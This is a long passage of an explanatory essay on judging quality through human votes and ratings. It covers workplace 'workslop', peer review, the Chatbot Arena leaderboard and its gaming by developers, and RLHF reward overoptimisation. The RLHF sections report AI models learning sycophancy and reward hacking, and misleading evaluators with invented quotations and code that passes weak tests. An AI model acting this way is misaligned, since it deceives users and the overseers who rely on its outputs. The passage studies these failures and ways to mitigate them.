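which BetterUp rounds to $9 million. The figure looks precise, but it depends on people correctly remembering how much time they lost and correctly recognising AI-generated work. Recruiters in the Dutch cover-letter experiment couldn't tell which letters ChatGPT had helped with, and office workers may likewise blame an LLM for a colleague's bad writing. The figure also leaves out the time that senders saved. If an employee saves three hours by generating a report and four colleagues each lose two, the company is five hours worse off. If only one colleague reads it, the company gains an hour, although the reader may not see it that way.

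The survey also can't rule out that office work was already full of empty documents before LLMs, because nobody asked the same questions in 2021. A fair comparison would have people grade reports from before and after ChatGPT without knowing the dates.

BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result. Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* describes the company as an AI coaching platform, and BetterUp tells customers that companies have invested in AI tools while neglecting the people who use them. By March 2026, the two groups had surveyed nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. In Canada, 44% had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted to sending it. The similar results suggest that the first survey wasn't a fluke, but the same organisations ran the later rounds.

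The damage to colleagues' reputations may matter more than the lost hours. According to Entrepreneur, nearly half of the American respondents saw a colleague as less creative and reliable after receiving workslop from them. People who work together can learn whose reports to trust, which is a better guide than polish, but an editor has no such experience with a stranger who submits a paper.

### Second-language authors and prestige

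Judging research by its prose was always hard on people who had to write in a second language. A good scientist who struggled with English could look careless, and less competent than a mediocre one who grew up speaking it. These scientists could benefit now that polished prose is no longer a reliable sign of good research.

LLMs seem to help researchers write more. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that authors posted between 36% and 60% more preprints after they began using LLMs, depending on the repository. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, the increase was about 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 24% to 46%. Some of the increase may have other causes, because the study didn't randomly assign LLMs and people may start using one when they have more papers to write. Feng and colleagues found that LLM-assisted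 papers in health informatics were more likely to have a first author from outside the English-speaking world.

There is less evidence that LLMs help these authors get accepted. At Organization Science, teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries were desk-rejected about 32 percentage points more often than other teams with similar AI scores. Using AI did not narrow this gap. Better English alone doesn't seem to be enough to close it, though differences in topic or method may explain much of it.

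Kusumegi and colleagues warn that if editors can no longer judge papers by their prose, they may turn to authors' reputations and institutions instead. This would hurt many of the researchers whom LLMs help, much as employers' reliance on past reviews can hurt newcomers on Freelancer.com. Their warning is a prediction, and none of the studies above measures whether reviewers give prestige more weight than they did before ChatGPT.

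Reviewers already gave an author's reputation a lot of weight. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which reviewers assessed the same finance manuscript under different names. Of those who saw only an unknown author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw only a Nobel laureate's. Past achievement is harder to fake than good prose and may be evidence of a new paper's quality, but a gap this large leaves an unknown author little chance of getting the same work accepted.

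*Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) cites several studies in which hiding authors' names reduced the advantage of well-known researchers. This works less well when reviewers can find the preprint online with the names attached. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that LLMs could help by checking claims and methods, but LLM reviewers can have the same bias. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an experiment in which an LLM gave identical manuscripts lower quality scores when the authors came from less prestigious institutions.

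In Bichler and Gopal's model, authors divide their effort between research and presentation. Suppose an hour of research raises a paper's chance of acceptance by 2 percentage points and an hour of polishing raises it by 1, so authors spend the hour on research. If an LLM lets them do the same polishing in ten minutes, an hour of polishing is worth up to 6 points and becomes the better use of their time until there is nothing left to polish. A review process that did no harm when polishing was slow can therefore start to draw effort away from research, even if reviewers behave as before. Journals can also respond by changing what they ask reviewers to judge.

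Bichler and Gopal recommend review forms on which reviewers assess a paper's contribution first, and separately from its presentation. The trade-off is the same as for the lender that deliberately underuses credit scores, and in their model it becomes more worthwhile as polish gets easier to produce.

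## User votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of LLMs, ask a question, read two answers and vote for the one they prefer. A journal can ask its reviewers to judge a paper's contribution separately from its presentation, but Arena voters give only an overall preference. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena.

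*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types a prompt, and two models chosen by the site answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before picking either answer, calling it a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't favor a model because its maker is famous.

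User votes avoid two problems with ordinary benchmarks. Developers can train a model on a fixed set of questions, but it's harder to prepare for whatever the public asks next. Users can also vote on responses to requests such as a wedding speech, which can't be graded with an answer key.

### From votes to scores

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports players. It gives each model a strength, and if two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that the first one wins is

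*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose model A beats model B in 200 of 300 battles (the site's term for these contests), and B beats model C in 225 of 300. A is twice as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, so strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit the results exactly. The formula predicts that A would beat C in 6 out of 7 battles, or 86%, even if the two have never been matched against each other. With hundreds of models, no strengths fit perfectly, so a program finds the ones that make the actual votes most likely.

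The site reports strengths on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead about 51%. On this scale, A leads B by 120 points and B leads C by 191.

The prediction for A and C assumes that A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C, but people's preferences may not follow this rule. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines where this assumption fails in the Arena's data. The method also assumes that all the models face similar questions. If A beat B mostly at poetry and B beat C mostly at programming, the results give little evidence of how A would do against C at either.

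### What a voter can judge

Voters know what they wanted from an answer. For a joke or a reworded email, their preference is nearly the same thing as quality. But if the answer contains a date, a legal rule or a drug dose, checking it can take longer than reading both answers, and voters get nothing for checking. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes that rankings of this kind reward perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain factual correctness, honesty and safety.

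Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of its answers and a friendlier one is wrong in 20%. Suppose also that voters reject an answer when they notice an error in it, and otherwise prefer the friendlier model 55% of the time. If they noticed every error, the friendlier model would win about 49% of its battles. If they noticed only a quarter of the errors, it would win about 53% and rank higher than the more accurate model.

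More votes won't correct this, because the extra voters miss the same errors. Voters who check more would help, as would questions on which errors are easy to see, such as a request for a web page that the voter can open and try.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement, quoted on the blog thezvi, advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the downloadable version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

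LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with their prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons. A commenter quoted on thezvi wrote that the winning answers seemed "absurdly obnoxious and bad". LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

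According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not made clear that the score did not apply to the downloadable model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He said reports of uneven quality arose because companies were still setting the models up. Neither statement addressed the complaint that Meta had advertised one model's score while releasing another.

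In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its own policies. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, let a developer publish a score for a model shortly before its general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again.

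The fall from 2nd to 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was. Scores on the leaderboard were close together, and The Decoder noted that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people used for their work. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of 101 models at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

The votes for the experimental version were real, and new voters asked the same question would probably have given it a similar score. The version resembled a weak applicant's tailored letter because it had the features that voters look for, but those features were little evidence of how useful the released model would be.

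### The best of 27 private versions

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the site covering about 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing Cohere's models too rarely.

Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many unreleased models under code names before choosing one to publish. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the first three months of the year. The researchers identified the makers by asking each anonymous model who had built it, so some attributions may be wrong.

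A developer that tests many variants can get a higher score by luck alone. Even if all 27 variants are equally good, their scores will differ because each depends on a limited number of votes. If these random errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors (the typical size of the error) above the true value.

The site now requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. With that many votes, the win rate of a model that wins about half its battles has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 points on the site's scale. The best of the 27 would therefore look about 22 points better than it is. In the ranking for the first week of September 2026, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), 22 points separated the model in third place (1504) from the one in 20th (1482).

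New votes correct for this kind of luck. If the site adds 9,000 votes cast after the release to the original 1,000, the expected advantage shrinks from 22 points to about 2.

But real variants are not equally good at winning votes. Choosing the top scorer also selects the one that voters really do prefer, and that part of its advantage remains however many new votes are added. Voters might prefer it because its answers are more accurate or because they contain more emojis, and we can't tell which from the score.

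Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is normal random variation. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

### Access to the questions

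Developers who run their own models for the site also receive the prompts that visitors send to those models, so more battles give them more information about what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which people can download but whose training data and code may be secret, had together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models had together received 8.9%.

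Old prompts are useful because many are repeated. About 7% of those from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025. The topics also reflect who uses the site. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

To estimate how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of the same small model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using an LLM to choose between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively.

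The audit became known for this relative gain of 112%, from 23.5% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the copy trained on no Arena data scored 66.5% and the copy trained on the most scored 65.9%. The extra training made the model much better at Arena-style questions but did not improve its general knowledge.

The audit also criticised how the site retired models. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score is based on the questions people asked before it was retired, and the mix of questions changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of questions, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three.

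### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepted some of the recommendations but disputed much of the evidence. The table lists the main points and the outcome of each.

| Point | Singh and colleagues | LMArena | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of the data | 8.9% for fully open-source models | 40.9% for all open models | Largely settled: adding the audit's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6% |
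| Gain from private testing | 50 to 100 points in simulations | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive | The simulated size depended on an assumption, but both sides accept that there is some gain at first |
| Identical models with different scores | 1052 and 1069 | Within the margin of error | Settled: chance explains the gap |
| Who could test privately | A few favoured developers | Anyone, under a policy public since March 2024 | The policy now says so explicitly, but who knew this in early 2025 is still disputed |
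| The 112% gain | Arena data greatly improves results | ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters | LMArena is right about the test, and the gain in human votes is unknown |
| How often models appear | Up to 34% of a day's battles for some models, 3.3% at most for others | Showing the best models more often improves the site for users | Since July 2025, the scoring has given less weight to battles between models that appear often |
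| Retired models | 205, mostly unannounced | Promised to mark them clearly | There is now a public list |

LMArena's objection to the simulations was sound, because the simulated gain grows with the assumed spread in quality among a developer's variants. The audit also reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's own figure of 11 points is close to what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should gain about 14.

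The two sides disagree more deeply about what private testing is for. LMArena argued that any large gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping developers find their best model "is a good thing". It is if the model that wins the most votes is the best one, but Singh and colleagues worried that it might only be the one best suited to the Arena. They presented the same four findings, on private testing, unequal data, overfitting and retired models, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in late 2025 (Singh and colleagues).

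In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that LMArena's first replies did not address the practice of choosing the best of many scores. He wanted each top model's listing to show how many variants its developer had tested and how the others had scored. Readers could then adjust for this selection themselves, since a score of 1450 from a single attempt is better evidence than the same score from the best of 27.

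Arena hasn't adopted this. Its policy still lets developers test as many variants as the system can handle and receive the results privately. Since September 2025, it has instead marked the score of an anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the developer chose the variant that appealed most to voters.

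### Style control

In 2024, before the audit, visitors wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked above models that seemed more capable. *Does style matter?*, by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tested whether long and well-formatted answers were part of the reason.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of A's odds of beating B is the difference between the logarithms of their strengths. LMSYS added a term for style:

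log odds that A wins = (log strength of A − log strength of B) + *γ* × (style difference)

The style difference for length is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. The program estimates *γ* from the votes along with the strengths. If longer answers win more often whichever model writes them, *γ* absorbs the benefit and the long-winded models lose the credit for it. LMSYS did the same for headings, lists and bold text.

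Length mattered most. After LMSYS put the features on a common scale, *γ* was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for each kind of formatting. A value of 0.249 means that, between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time.

With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, while the top model stayed 1st. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st.

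The correction can remove real differences in quality along with the effect of length. A worked explanation of a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and may also be better. LMSYS acknowledged that its method can't separate the effects of length and quality, because it only observes answers that models happened to give. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers would have to show randomly chosen voters longer and shorter versions of the same answer.

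The regression can also remove too little, since it covers only the features on its list. Suppose two equally accurate models write answers of the same length and format, but one begins by praising the question and wins 55% of the votes as a result. The regression has no term for praise, so it counts the extra votes as strength and puts the flattering model about 35 points ahead.

When The Decoder looked at the leaderboard with style control on, the experimental version of Maverick had dropped only from 2nd to 5th, far above the released version's 32nd place. The four listed features therefore probably explained only part of the experimental version's appeal, though the comparison is rough because the two versions may have differed in more than style.

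A later version of the method, described by Arena, also controlled for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, as judged by another LLM. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones in 64% of battles. With the new controls, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell further, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Under the original controls, models had therefore been getting credit for cheerfulness as if it were substance. A developer can also read the new list of controls and look for a feature it doesn't cover.

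Arena has kept changing how it corrects for bias in votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes in May 2026 from conversations that had started with a single model. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had started with, so Arena added a term for each bias. Earlier, in August 2025, it stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

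### Arena in 2026

The leaderboard is now a large business. LMArena (2026) announced $150 million of new investment in January, and by June its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The revenue comes from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, including companies whose models Arena ranks. Arena publishes its scoring code and some of its data, which lets outsiders check the calculations but not the votes it keeps private.

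Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, but the leading models' scores are still too close to rank them with confidence. In the first week of September, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4. With a 2-point lead, a model would be expected to win about 50.3% of the votes between the two. All of the top ten scored above 1492, so the first-place model would be expected to beat the tenth less than 53% of the time.

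The site now shows this uncertainty by giving each model a range of possible ranks, which Arena calls a rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its highest plausible score. The site still lists models in order of score, each in a separate position, but counts two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

Arena also tries to prevent vote rigging. Keeping the models anonymous helps, but a determined voter can ask a model who made it or recognise its style. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 research showing that such attacks could be cheap. Arena discards conversations in which visitors try to identify a model. These accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

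Some newer rankings rely less on votes. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks based on what users do, such as downloading a finished file, asking for another attempt or expressing disapproval. These signs can mislead too. One score measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model that never failed got no credit. Another measured whether a model fixed mistakes after the user corrected it, which gave models that made more mistakes more chances to do well. Arena changed both scores in the autumn.

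In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and cases where an agent misleadingly presents a task as complete. A voter comparing two pleasant answers would often miss these. Arena has also trained models to predict its users' preferences, and since July it has used them to rank other models without waiting for new votes (Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026)).

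Critics of the main leaderboard mostly accept that it measures something real, but dispute what. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are "to typical users on typical queries", rather than how well a model does in long tasks with real consequences. That may be close to what someone choosing a model to chat with wants to know, but it leaves out most of what matters to someone choosing one to review contracts.

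When the audit came out, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested looking at what people pay for instead. OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models, publishes how much its customers use each one. These customers use the models for real work and lose money if they choose badly, so they have more reason than an Arena voter to check the answers, and they often run their own tests. But usage also depends on price, and Willison pointed out that a single large customer could shift the ranking by changing models.

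## Training AI models on human approval

Leaderboards use people's votes to rank finished models. Developers also use people's judgments to train models, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF can teach qualities, such as helpfulness, that no simple program can check. But the model learns to produce whatever raters approve of, which may not be what the developers wanted.

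### From ratings to a reward model

Training on human approval starts with an LLM that can already follow instructions. The LLM writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.

Training takes far more judgments than people could supply, so the developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model is usually an LLM adapted to output a number instead of text. If it gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability

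1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from Chatbot Arena, where each score is the logarithm of a strength. If two answers score 2 and 1, there is a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first. If the rater picks the second, training lowers the first answer's score slightly and raises the second's. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

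Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the LLM writes *n* answers to a request and the user gets the one with the highest score. The LLM doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the LLM writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, and the penalty grows as the LLM's answers move away from the ones it gave before this training.

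Both methods favour high-scoring answers, whatever the reason for the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the consequences for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a penalty changes the probability of each answer according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*s* × score)

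where *s* is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original LLM agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time, so the reward model scores it one point higher. At a strength of 1, the trained LLM agrees 40% of the time, and at a strength of 3, 83% of the time. Nobody intended this, and the LLM needs no plan to deceive anyone.

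This can happen only if the original LLM sometimes agrees, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. The reward model also has to learn the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues compared the scores of agreeing and correcting answers and found that agreeing answers often scored higher. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high score without doing the intended task.

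Ratings are also less reliable than the method assumes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that two raters typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. Random disagreement averages out over many ratings, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. When the most inconsistent raters were removed, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

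### The overoptimisation curve

To test how far a reward model can be trusted, researchers need to know the true quality of a great many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the cost of asking people by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, and then optimised LLMs against the smaller models' scores.

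The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. Researchers use the term "overoptimisation" for the stage in which more optimisation makes answers worse.

The horizontal axis of this curve is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original LLM's. For best-of-*n* sampling it depends only on *n*:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *d* = √KL, the gold score closely followed

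true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

A score of 0 is the original LLM's average, and each unit is one standard deviation. The constant *α* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. The table uses *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.3, chosen for illustration.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
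| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, which is near *n* = 43. Choosing from 1,000 answers takes 250 times as much computation as choosing from four and gives a barely better result. Someone who saw only the proxy score would think the extra answers were still helping.

Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*), with its own constants. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing.

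"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, one of four, was mainly responsible for the fall in quality. Heavy optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the model's scores for those answers no longer track quality.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the LLM directly on the raters' choices, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar formula fits their results, using GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

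The gold model is right by definition, so these experiments leave out the mistakes that human raters make. An LLM trained with a reward model that predicts raters perfectly could still learn to exploit those mistakes.

### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people on two tasks that have known correct answers. In the first, an LLM read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second, an LLM wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked, which they could check by running it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money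 for correct verdicts.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the LLM with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model. The students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

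Evaluators approved more of the LLM's answers after it was trained, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The last column of the table shows the false-positive rate on questions that the LLM got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
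| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators were right less than half the time on the reading task, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained LLM invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and it stopped contradicting itself when defending a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained LLM's program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained LLM's program failed the student's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the trained LLM's programs, so they had not become lazier.

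As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained LLMs on true correctness. Those LLMs did get better at the tasks, and the false-positive rate rose much less, so the imperfect reward seemed to be the cause.

### The dispute over the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll identify serious problems with the experiment. Its code cut off the passages after a few hundred words, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. An LLM trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly more often, so it can only raise its score by sounding right. In the reruns, the LLM chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

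The critique, which ICLR published on its blog, also reports a corrected run of the version with Chatbot Arena votes. With full passages for both models and a newer LLM, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer LLM but cut passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the proxy score rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older LLM or other details.

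*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argued that many developers have to shorten texts to save computing power, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long document. The original paper mentioned neither condition and presented its set-up as standard practice.

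The critics' case is strong for the reading task. The experiment shows what RLHF does when the LLM can't find the right answer, so it is a poor guide to what RLHF does when the LLM could raise its score by being right. Similarly, the Brazilian entrance exam worked well under high stakes because studying was a good way to pass.

The programming result has held up better so far, mainly because nobody has rerun it. The experiment truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, and they didn't repeat any of the tests with human evaluators.

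*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off between approval and honesty. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a set of tasks called Marketplace, it also substantially increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

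The clearest case outside a laboratory involved GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025, and users soon found that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting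 sycophancy.

The results of OpenAI's standard tests before the release were generally good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The user trial was a weak check because it had the same bias as the training signal. If people give more thumbs-up to a model that flatters them, they will probably also prefer it in a trial. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, so their doubts deserved more weight than the size of their group suggested.

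By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving acceptably. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good.

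OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and didn't publish tests that separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. Even so, the critics of the reading experiment accept that optimising for users' feedback has misled people in practice. They distinguish users' feedback from that of paid raters, who have instructions to follow and no personal stake in the answer.

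### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before quality falls. In the worked example, that means choosing from about 43 answers rather than 1,000. The penalty for moving away from the original LLM has much the same effect. In the gold-model experiments, the penalty stopped the LLM sooner but didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the original.

It is hard to know where to stop, because the proxy score doesn't show when true quality begins to fall. OpenAI has reported that models it trained to summarise text typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 before that happened. Best-of-*n* sampling would need about 60,000 answers per request to reach the same divergence. But the safe limit depends on the reward model, especially the number of ratings used to train it.

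Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how. In their theory, the best achievable gain from *M* comparisons grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of KL and ln *M*)

Comparisons help by identifying the best of the answers they cover, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws rises. Optimising much beyond a KL divergence of ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, adds risk but no gain that the data can support. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the KL divergence worth reaching, but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

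They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, the rule explained 99% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57% for a straight line. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They have not yet tested the rule with human ratings.

Developers can go further by collecting fresh ratings as the LLM changes, so that the reward model learns about new kinds of answers. If they cover a distance *d* in *k* rounds, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts a gain of *βd* ln *k* over covering it in one round. This assumes the constants stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

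None of this helps when the raters are wrong. In the experiments with human evaluators, approval was higher after training, so a developer tracking approval would have seen no reason to stop.

### Several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers they score differently. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point. They then scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for differences among the scores.

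Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 9, 3, 3, 3 and 2, and all give another answer 3.5. The first answer has the higher average, 4 against 3.5, but only because of the 9, which is probably a mistake. The cautious rule compares the lowest scores, 2 and 3.5, so it picks the second answer.

In a set-up like the one with the gold model, both cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-*n* sampling, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. When a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, the cautious rules achieved a final true score up to about 75% higher than a single reward model did. Plain averaging still led to overoptimisation with those labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small distance penalty to eliminate overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced answer quality.

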